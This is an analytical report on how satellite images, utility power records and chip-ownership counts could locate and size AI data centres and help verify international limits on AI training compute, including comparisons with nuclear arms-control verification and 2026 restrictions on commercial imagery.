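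A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Its outdoor cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings, and nothing else on the outside distinguishes it. Photographs from aircraft show finer detail than satellite images, as well as the sides of a building, which helps a little in finding a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents but not one with 100. Taking them also requires access to a state's airspace, which the state can refuse.

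These steps apply to typical designs, which some large AI data centres do not follow. Amazon's first five buildings at its Madison Mega Site have an estimated 57 MW of IT power each, nearly six times the supposed limit for detection, but no obvious cooling fans outside. The Abilene site, at several hundred megawatts, uses air-cooled chillers, which do not need cooling towers. A searcher who took missing fans or towers as a sign of a small site would underestimate the size of both.

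Another weakness of the analysis is that its 10 MW limit comes from Clymer's program alone, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. They note that one success at that size shows that such sites can be detected, but not that smaller ones can't. Intelligence agencies may also do better than Clymer's program.

Koopmanschap and Barten also cite Epoch AI's catalogue as a practical example of detection and give its coverage as 15%. That figure dates from November 2025, and Epoch AI has since raised it to 46%. Neither percentage is a detection rate, because Epoch AI deliberately leaves out many small and older sites.

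### How small a site matters?

Whether missing small sites is acceptable depends on what an agreement prohibits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI development, four of which set a strict limit on training compute. These limits range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 19 months at theoretical peak speed to reach a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A real training run would take several years, so an agreement with that limit could still work if a few sites of this size were missed. If the limit were 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the site in a shipping container could reach it in about two months at peak speed, or six months at a third of that speed, and no known search method would reliably find that site.

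The size of data centre that matters is also shrinking. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that today needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, and so a site that is hard to miss, would need about 11,000 in two years. In four years it would need about 1,200, which would fit in a building that looks like a hotel from above.

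Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt also increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If searchers cannot recognise sites smaller than 10 MW, the compute that fits below that limit would rise from 10,000 to about 26,000 H100-equivalents in two years. That amount also depends on who makes the chips, since 10 MW at Colossus 2 supports about two and a half times as much compute as 10 MW at Huawei's Horinger campus.

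### Searching through power records

A data centre that looks ordinary may still stand out in a utility's records. Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, but a data centre's demand is high around the clock. A utility could therefore list every customer with a large, steady load and find out what each one does.

The list would include many other businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a research estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide at a threshold of 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously, and large hospitals and university campuses have high demand at all hours. Cryptocurrency mines are especially similar to AI data centres because they are also buildings full of computers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines in the United States,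 with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

Most of these users are easy to rule out by checking what they make. A smelter, for example, has a business licence, deliveries and a product. At 1 MW the list is much longer, because it also includes hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. Data centres alone number between about 1,300 and 30,000. At 100 kW, a site is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers in the United States.

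Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about power records than Koopmanschap and Barten are. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and consider that too little to make searching power records useful. The two pairs differ partly because they have different purposes in mind. A utility can easily see a 6 MW load but can learn little from it about what the customer is doing.

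A steady load is also a less safe assumption for AI than for ordinary computing, because training runs pause and customer demand varies with the time of day. Hourly readings would average out the brief pauses in training, but a search only for perfectly flat power use could still miss a site that serves the public.

Power records are most useful when combined with images, because a building can look ordinary and still use an unusual amount of electricity. Suppose that in the hypothetical search above, all ten hidden data centres had a steady load of 10 MW or more, but only 50 of the 1,000 buildings flagged by mistake did. Checking power records would then cut the shortlist from about 1,010 buildings to 60. A government can order this check at home, but abroad it needs the cooperation of the other country's utilities, which it is least likely to get in the countries it suspects most.

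Other technical methods are less useful in a search. The heaviest data traffic in a training run stays inside the building's own network, so outsiders see little of it. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions must be near the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country.

### When the owner is hiding

Deliberate concealment weakens all of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider a site at the top of that range difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000.

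Both are judgements, not test results, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe the uncertainty as large. A proper test would measure how many deliberately hidden sites searchers miss. Intelligence agencies may have run similar tests, but any results are secret. Whistleblowers and inspectors could reveal a site that no sensor would pick up.

### What chip counts rule out

A hidden data centre needs chips, and a few companies sell nearly all of them. If analysts know how many chips exist and who owns most of them, the number left unaccounted for limits how much compute anyone could be hiding. Unlike the other methods, counting chips works even if the hidden sites are small.

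Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. Of 20.2 million chips sold, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a named owner. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They call the units "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the limit is an amount of compute rather than a number of physical chips.

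Much of the "other" group is not hidden. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, it includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. CoreWeave, the largest of these cloud companies, has 850 MW of active data centre capacity. If its sites have about as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 1, it has between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether the 850 MW includes cooling. That would be 15–20% of the group's compute.

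Epoch AI's ownership data do not show which country the chips are in, let alone which building. A company could own chips openly and still keep some of them at an undisclosed site. The limit of a million therefore holds only if the known owners can show where their 15.7 million H100-equivalents are.

Chips also change hands without the transfer appearing in the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 in breach of US export controls, with a median of 660,000. The ownership figures for China exclude these chips. Some are presumably still counted as their first buyer's, so a chip's recorded owner may not be its actual owner. The top of the range exceeds the total that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for.

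Even if the limit of a million H100-equivalents were exact, it would leave room for a lot of hidden computing power. A million is more than the AI company xAI had in total at the end of 2025, and about 90% of the 1.11 million that Epoch AI listed for Colossus 2 when its database had 96 sites. Satellite images are much better than the chip count at ruling out a single hidden site that large. The chip count is more useful for the total across many small sites, where images fail. A million H100-equivalents could be split across 200 sites of 5,000 each.

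The figures are also a year old. Epoch AI estimates that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the unaccounted-for share stayed at 5%, the amount somebody could hide would have grown with the total.

These problems are easier to solve for new chips than for old ones. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 factories needed for AI chip production, compared with hundreds or thousands of data centres that an inspector might have to consider. They recommend monitoring both, but expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, governments would have to search for hidden compute only once, when the agreement began. Finding the chips already sold by then would still be difficult.

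## Could this monitoring help verify rules on AI development?

Public monitoring could help governments check whether another country has listed its large data centres correctly. It could do much less to check what those data centres compute, which is what rules on AI development mainly concern. No treaty yet limits AI training, so the evidence for these judgements comes from proposals, calculations and the history of arms control.

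### What verification requires

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement follow its rules. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) start from confidential declarations, in which AI companies and cloud providers would report which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they use them for. A verifier would have to check that the declared work took place and complied with the rules. It would also have to check that the declarations were complete, with no unreported work at declared sites and no undeclared clusters. An undeclared cluster could be in a secret building or in a spare room of a known data centre.

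A violator needs to defeat only one of these checks. Suppose a verifier has a 90% chance of noticing a false report about a declared site but a 20% chance of finding a hidden site. A state that wanted to cheat would build a hidden site, so the verifier would catch it about 20% of the time.

Public evidence is most useful for checking a state's list of declared sites. A verifier could compare each declaration with satellite images, permits and utility statements, and ask the state about any large undeclared site that trackers had found. Images can also contradict a declared capacity if the gap is large. At Epoch AI's stated accuracy, and if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an honestly declared 100 MW site would be estimated at 200 MW or more in fewer than one case in 200. A gap of that size would justify an inspection. But images could not show that a site declared at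 100 MW had 110 MW, and the extra 10 MW could power about 10,000 H100s.

It is harder to check whether the list of declared sites is complete, because searchers often miss sites below about 10 MW and owners can disguise larger ones. Public evidence shows almost nothing about what a declared site is computing.

### How four proposals use satellites and power data

Most of the detailed proposals for international agreements on AI include satellites, but few rely on them. Koopmanschap and Barten list the methods in eight such proposals. Six include satellite images and five include monitoring of power consumption, while seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations.

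Of the four proposals compared here, Wasil and colleagues' gives satellites the largest role. Five of their ten methods need little or no access to the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records. They consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because the heat from chips is difficult to mask. They also list ways to hide the heat, such as building underground or pumping it into a large body of water. Even without these measures, a chiller radiates only a tiny fraction of the heat it removes, and there is little evidence that a search of infrared images could find a hidden site.

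Wasil and colleagues also suggest using a site's energy use to estimate how much computation it has done. Some chips do far more computation than others with the same energy, so the verifier would have to know which chips the site uses. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

Scher and Thiergart trust tracking chips more than searching for buildings. They note that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips and link them for one large training run. The state could also power these clusters without the public grid. They point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

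Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as one of 15 supplementary methods, each too narrow or too easy to evade to complete any part of verification on its own. The images can still help indirectly, because an owner who wants to hide a data centre from satellites may have to build it underwater or underground, which costs more and involves more people who could reveal it.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also give satellites a supporting role. Images can show the rough scale of a data centre, and power data can help reveal sites missing from a declaration, but they conclude that a state cannot reliably check another state's computations unless that other state cooperates. Power data is also sensitive, because a map of the grid shows an adversary where the important loads are.

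| Proposal | Role of satellite images | Role of power data | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Finding undeclared sites without a state's consent | Finding sites and estimating their total computation | A combination of ten methods |
| Scher and Thiergart | Secondary to tracking chips | Too weak to find sites with 5,000 chips | Chip tracking and inspections |
| Baker and colleagues | Choosing sites for inspection | Sensors inside declared sites | Chip security features, monitoring devices and staff |
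| Harack and colleagues | Checking declarations | Finding sites missing from declarations | Inspected hardware and confidential tests |

The proposals differ partly because they set different standards. Wasil and colleagues include any method that could detect some violations, and expect several imperfect methods to cover one another's gaps. A satellite search can meet that standard but fail the one Baker and colleagues use, which is whether a method would work against a state determined to cheat.

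Public images are easier to share than secret intelligence. Harack and colleagues describe a dilemma for states that discover a violation through spying, because revealing the evidence may also reveal how they got it. A government can show a commercial image to anyone, and other governments can buy their own image of the same place. This could help a state persuade its allies or an international agency that an accusation was justified.

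### What inspections, hardware and staff would add

Inspectors could do much of what satellites cannot, if states let them in. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspections could start without any new technology. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that no one removes any.

Inspectors also need to know that a chip is the same one they counted last time. A register could give each chip an identity and record its owner and location. Harack and colleagues mention a simple way to identify chips without trusting their electronics, which is to mark them with adhesive glitter and photograph the result. The glitter settles in a random pattern that would be very hard to copy, so an inspector could compare it with the earlier photograph. Harack and colleagues suggest a thorough initial check followed by checks of small samples, because inspecting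 millions of chips frequently and in detail would be infeasible.

Counting a data centre's chips does not show what they are used to compute. Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, discuss checking this through "compute accounting". The data centre records all its work, and the verifier repeats a sample of it on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the verifier subtracts the confirmed work from the total the chips could have done. The remainder must be too small for a prohibited training run.

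The share of computing left unaccounted for has to be very small at a large site. Suppose 100,000 H100s each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second on average. In a year they could complete about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take only 0.8% of that, so to rule one out, a verifier would have to account for more than 99% of the site's work. Estimates of a site's power from outside are nowhere near precise enough to do this.

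One alternative is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but very slow connections to the outside. The slow links could carry text answers to customers but not the updates that groups must exchange when they train a model together. At the same speed per chip, an isolated group would need about six years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but only seven and a half months to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The method would therefore suit a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP much better than one of 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also become less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication between groups.

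Companies and governments would not want a rival to see their models or data. Harack and colleagues propose that a data centre calculate a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from its data and programs as it uses them. The owner could not later substitute other data without changing the code. A neutral data centre, built and secured jointly by both sides, could then run agreed tests on the real data and release only the result. For example, it could report that a training run had stayed below the limit without revealing the model.

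These technical systems are not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centre computations cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade monitoring built into chips or attached to them until researchers solve several open problems. The most precise version might require a monitoring device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

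Whistleblower programmes could start sooner. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built or maintained the data centres. Any of them might reveal a violation that no satellite could show. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016, three people revealed that the investment bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, and they received $83 million. But a state could assign a violation to a small, loyal and closely watched group. Baker and colleagues also note that automation may reduce the number of people needed to develop AI, leaving fewer potential witnesses.

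### Site sizes and training limits

Whether satellite images can help verify a limit on training compute depends on the size of the smallest site that could break the limit. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. If a training run achieves 40% of the 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. They would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations (FLOP) in about 29 days.

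The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. A site of about 10 MW, the lower limit of what a satellite search might find, could power 10,000 H100s and cross this threshold in a month. Colossus 2, one of the largest sites, would take less than five hours at its estimated size in late November 2026, assuming the same speed per H100-equivalent.

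The next table shows how many H100s could reach each limit in 90 days, assuming the same 40% of peak speed and about 1 kW of power per chip.

| Limit on training compute | H100s needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 320,000 | 320 MW |

A single site that could break the limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days would be among the largest in the world, and trackers would have a good chance of finding it. A site of 32 MW should also be recognisable if nobody tried to hide it. Images would be a poor way to enforce the two lower limits.

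Even for the higher limits, the table overstates how easy detection would be. An owner who could wait a year instead of 90 days would need only about a quarter as many chips. The owner could also divide the work between sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that using 20 data centres might make a run 30% more expensive, which a state could easily afford. With that penalty, reaching 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days would take about 42,000 H100s. Nine sites would be enough, each with fewer than 5,000 chips and needing less than 6 MW.

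The strictest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), also has Scher as lead author and sets a much lower limit on unmonitored clusters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor training above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and any cluster with more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s need roughly 19 kW, about as much as 18 American homes use on average, so no satellite search could find them.

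At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The low limit makes more sense as protection against many clusters working together. Twenty such clusters could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three months if the connections between them caused no delay. An agreement with this limit would have to rely on chip records, inspections and informants.

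A limit on the speed of a computing cluster would be easier to check than a limit on training, because it applies to the equipment and not to how the owner uses it. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would prohibit systems faster than 10<sup>19</sup> or 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. These limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at peak speed on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 10 and 100 MW. An agreement would have to specify the number format. Images could reveal many violations of the higher limit. A ban on building new data centres above 100 MW would be even easier to check with images, since construction at that scale takes many months and is easy to see.

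### The US rule on remote access

Some rules depend on who uses a data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

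The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, said it issued the rule to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computing from data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre needs a licence. Suppose a Malaysian company runs a 100 MW site with Nvidia chips and only local customers. It then rents half of the chips to a company registered in Singapore whose parent is in Beijing. The buildings, cooling equipment and power supply stay the same, but the owner may now need a licence. To check this, an official would need the rental contract, the customer's ownership records and evidence of how much compute the customer used.

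Earlier US measures raised the same difficulty. Guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May made a licence requirement depend on where a customer's ultimate parent company was located. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes another rule, in force since 15 January 2026, on exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. Officials can consider applications case by case only if exporters meet conditions that include customer checks and safeguards on remote access. An outside observer could not see whether a company had done the checks or put the safeguards in place.

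Images could still help officials decide where to look. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS cited a risk of diversion. Qualifying American companies are exempt. If an exporter named a shipment's destination, an image could show whether the building existed and had enough cooling for the chips. An estimate of a site's total compute would also set an upper limit on how much it could rent to Chinese companies, though neither check would identify the customer.

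### The nuclear comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, offers a model for combining satellite images with other evidence. According to Wasil and colleagues, the IAEA routinely uses these images to assess what states declare about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Its inspectors also examine numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened or moved a container of nuclear material.

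A similar agency for AI could start by comparing a state's list of data centres with commercial satellite images. If an image showed an undeclared building with cooling for 60 MW, the agency could ask what it was. The state might say it was a cryptocurrency mine, and inspectors could visit to check for AI chips. If the state refused the visit, the agency could treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as Baker and colleagues say happens in nuclear non-proliferation. They also suggest copying the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

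Independent groups already monitor nuclear sites much as Epoch AI monitors data centres. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, which used commercial images to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. But the IAEA has other sources of leads besides public images. Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

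Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a limited precedent for using satellites to verify rules on AI. According to Harack and colleagues, every agreement on controlling nuclear weapons before 1987 relied on each side's own means of verification. But the main limits in the 1970s covered objects that satellites could count, such as missile launchers. Later treaties added inspections. The verification protocol of the 1991 START treaty ran to 500 pages, and its successor, New START, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year.

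START also included commitments not to interfere with the other side's monitoring. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar commitments for AI. An agreement could, for example, forbid owners from hiding cooling equipment under a roof. That would make images of declared sites more reliable, but it would not stop a state from hiding an undeclared site.

The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weakest for what happens inside a declared site. The IAEA checks whether nuclear material is missing, but an AI agency could count every chip correctly and still miss a violation, because training a prohibited model leaves the chips in place and looking the same.

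A violation could also be over before the next image is taken. Under nuclear agreements, how often inspectors must visit depends on how long a state would need to build a weapon. A site with 10,000 chips would need 29 days to reach a training limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The 14-week gap between images at Horinger would have left time for three such training runs. Taking images more often would still not show what a site trained.

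AI inspections should be easier than nuclear ones in one respect. Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors at a nuclear weapons base may notice military secrets, whereas someone walking through a data centre would mostly see racks, cables and the building's layout. To keep inspections acceptable, they advise states not to put AI chips next to sensitive military equipment. Disclosing locations may be more contentious, and Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist revealing where their chips are. Baker and colleagues reply to the same concern that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

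States would demand more certainty where a secret violation could do more harm. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, told Congress in defending the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without formal verification, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after solving the problem of verification, which took decades. Harack and colleagues expect states to demand strong verification for AI because a secret violation could bring a large strategic advantage.

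## Should policy rely on outside monitoring, on mandatory reporting, or on both?

Most government decisions about data centres require less certainty than a treaty on AI would. A grid planner can work with a rough estimate of a site's power, and an inspector needs only a good reason to visit. Scher and Thiergart would rather international agreements track chips than buildings, but think focusing on data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where the parties are less hostile.

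A government can estimate the size of data centres from outside, as Epoch AI does, or require owners to report it. Doing both makes sense because images can reveal a site that an owner has left out of a report, and reports can include facts about chips and electricity use that no image shows.

### The case for outside monitoring

Satellite images show construction progress independently of what a company reports. At Ajman, an image from 3 April 2025 showed unfinished foundations, although Khazna had originally planned to open by the third quarter of that year. But trackers take many chip counts, including those for Colossus 2, from company statements and filings, so estimates of compute would get worse if companies disclosed less.

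Monitoring is also cheap by government standards. At $1,000 an image, photographing 96 sites every month costs about as much per year as New Jersey's $1.1 million fine against a single data centre. Skilled staff cost extra. A trained imagery analyst calls the work "a complicated art" in a Federation of American Scientists report.

Satellites can also photograph countries that publish little. The Federation considers images particularly useful for China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. However, analysts seldom have air permits or planning documents from these countries to compare with the images, so their estimates are less certain.

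Finally, other people can check public evidence. Epoch AI says most of its sources are publicly accessible. A state legislator can show the same satellite image to a company, a utility and a court, but could not do so with an intelligence report.

### What the Federation recommends

The Federation advises AI researchers to use its list of construction stages and visible features as a guide. It wants policymakers to include satellite images in their assessments of very large data centres at home and abroad, to help with energy planning, forecasting and analysis of international competition. It recommends that US state governments and civil society groups use images to check whether developers meet their legal obligations. It also recommends that international organisations consider images as one way to verify future AI agreements, as the International Atomic Energy Agency uses them for nuclear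 safeguards.

The advice to state governments and civil society has the best support, because anyone can count the turbines at a site and compare the count with the site's permit. In Memphis the pictures came from an aeroplane, but the Federation argues that satellite images would also have worked.

The Federation's evidence on energy planning is weaker. Its example is Colossus 1, where an image from October 2025 showed a third substation about the same size as one with a planned capacity of 150 MW. The Federation inferred that the third could also supply about 150 MW, which matched plans the utility had announced in May. The image therefore confirmed a published figure and would have added little for a planner who already had it.

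The recommendations mainly apply to sites that are already known. The Federation considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, and its study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

### The Heim and Pilz critique

According to the Federation, Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use in tracking the spread of computing power because they show little about chips and power consumption. Later work has addressed these limits to different degrees.

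The trackers have made the most progress on power. Epoch AI's capacity estimates are usually accurate enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one. But Heim and Pilz were concerned with consumption, and capacity is only its upper limit. The best outside evidence on consumption comes from the gas deliveries and exhaust at the Southaven plant that powers Colossus 2. This works only for sites with their own gas supply.

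The earlier point about chips still holds when images are the only evidence. Estimates of compute are good when a company has published its chip count, as SpaceX did, but much less certain for a site such as Huawei's Horinger campus, where the top of the range was almost four times the bottom.

The critique matters most in the countries where the Federation considers images most useful, because those countries publish few of the permits, filings and company statements that the answer to Heim and Pilz relied heavily on. A government can use images to learn whether a known site in such a country is growing, but it also needs information about chip sales to learn how much compute the country has gained.

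### When an estimate meets a legal threshold

An estimate given without its error range can mislead officials. Suppose a law applies to data centres with more than 100 MW of IT power, and a regulator has only an outside estimate of a site's size. The next table uses Epoch AI's stated accuracy (within a factor of 1.4, 80% of the time) and the same assumption that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

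| Estimated IT power | Chance that the site really exceeds 100 MW |
|---|---|
| 110 MW | 64% |
| 125 MW | 80% |
| 140 MW | 90% |
| 154 MW | 95% |
| 184 MW | 99% |

A regulator that acted against every site estimated at 110 MW would be wrong more than a third of the time. It would make even more mistakes if owners deliberately built sites just below the limit.

Figures can also become confusing when other researchers repeat them. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* reports that Colossus 2 supported roughly 770,000 GPUs in July 2026, while the figures in SpaceX's filing add up to about 440,000 chips. The two sources may be counting different things, but an official who took both at face value would think the site had grown by three-quarters.

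Trackers can help by giving the range with every estimate. Regulators can avoid most of the problem by treating an estimate as a reason to ask the owner for records, and basing any penalty on those records or an inspection.

### Could published locations help an attacker?

Some companies keep the exact locations of their data centres secret. Yglesias writes that Amazon's US-East-1 cluster is known to be in Northern Virginia, but that the company withholds the addresses for security reasons.

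Data centres can become military targets. In early March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. There is no public evidence that the attackers used a tracker's database.

Removing large sites from public databases would give them little protection against a hostile state. Such a state could use purchased images, press reports or local informants to find a building the size of several football fields. Permits often give the address, and in Memphis the utility marked two of xAI's substations on a satellite image.

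Publishing a detailed map of a site's equipment is riskier than publishing its address. Epoch AI's Satellite Explorer outlines the substations, generators and cooling units on sharp images. A saboteur with no training in reading images could use these outlines to identify the equipment that keeps the site running. Epoch AI could publish the outlines later or in less detail, but that would make it harder for readers to check its count of cooling units.

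### Who can withhold the pictures?

Bad weather can stop a buyer from getting a satellite image, and the war with Iran showed that satellite companies and governments can too.

The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) reports that Planet Labs, a Californian satellite company, first delayed its high-resolution images of the Middle East by 96 hours. Before the delay, customers could usually get them within a few hours. In March, Planet lengthened the delay to two weeks to stop adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians. Vantor, the other major American provider, also delayed or blocked images. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reports that both companies said no government had ordered these first restrictions.

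On 4 April, Planet went further and told customers it would withhold images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely at the US government's request, according to Shakil (2026), *Satellite firm Planet Labs indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. Planet said the government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same. But Ynetnews' *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* reports that the government had not contacted other providers, which applied their own controls. Planet still released some images case by case for urgent or public-interest needs. Media outlets said the policy could significantly hamper journalists, researchers and independent analysts, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*.

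In early July, Planet restored access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026), but some restrictions remained. In October, Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that it could not deliver high-resolution images of "no-go security zones". Over the previous six months, these zones had covered parts of the Middle East and "even some places in Europe and North America", though they had recently shrunk. Apollo Mapping has supplied images for Epoch AI's Satellite Explorer, so restrictions like these could directly affect the main public tracker.

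Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) was still reporting on the US government's request at the end of November. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) notes that Planet's restrictions also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, where images help people assess harm to civilians. The restrictions were meant to protect American troops, but they also affected people who wanted the images for other reasons, and could have affected anyone tracking a data centre in the region.

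Governments can sometimes restrict satellite images without a legal order. Ballinger and Toombs (2026), in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*, argue that satellite companies take US requests seriously because the American government is their biggest customer. A government could use its influence as a customer to restrict images of a data centre, although there is no public evidence that any has done so.

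The 2026 restrictions probably did limited damage to the tracking of construction. A two-week delay hardly matters for a building that takes 18 to 30 months to complete. Planet's images were unavailable for about three months, less than half the gap between two of Epoch AI's images of Amazon's Ridgeland site, and customers could later fill in what they had missed. Free images from Europe's Sentinel satellites also remained available. TheWrap's article, for example, included one from 13 March showing smoke from a fire at a port on the Gulf of Oman.

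Withholding images would do more harm if someone needed them quickly, for example to count turbines before a permit hearing. Withholding them is also a particular problem for the Federation's advice, because two of the three countries the Federation singles out, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, are in the Middle East. A government that plans to rely on commercial images should buy them from companies in several countries and keep its own archive.

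### Does a site's size still indicate danger?

Monitoring large data centres helps with AI safety only if dangerous models come from large data centres. Scher and Thiergart call the compute used in the main stage of training a "highly imperfect proxy for risk". They cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year, and that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year. Together, these trends would cut the training cost by a factor of almost four each year, so a model that cost $100 million to train could be matched for about $6.6 million two years later.

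Developers can also stay below a compute limit by dividing a training run among several smaller sites, a practice known in earlier research as "structured training", after a similar way of avoiding limits in finance. Some of the danger may also come from using a model after training. Small models already run on a laptop, so no list of data centres would help if a model that small became capable of serious harm.

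However, companies with the most compute can also use better algorithms to train still more capable models. Scher and Thiergart therefore think watching these companies may be enough for a policy aimed only at the most capable models at any given time. In the best case, a verifier might only need to follow the 50 largest data centres in the world. They think it more likely that a treaty would have to cover much more compute, especially over time.

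Epoch AI's list of 99 sites is about the right length for that best case. A data centre's size is still a reasonable guide to who could train the next leading model, but it is a poor way to tell who could reproduce one from a few years ago.

### What owners must report

The European Union imposes one of the broadest reporting duties. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, except those used only for defence or civil protection. Rules adopted in 2024 require operators to report their floor area, IT power, electricity and water use, and reused heat each year. If an operator reported that a site used 400 gigawatt-hours in a year, regulators would know that it drew 46 MW on average, which an outsider could not measure from satellite images.

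The EU threshold of 500 kW is also much lower than a satellite search could match. A site that size could hold about 360 H100s, and satellite searches often miss sites many times larger. But the EU designed the reports for energy policy, so operators do not have to state how many AI chips they have or who uses them. The European Commission publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The directive also tells operators to publish information themselves, except for trade secrets.

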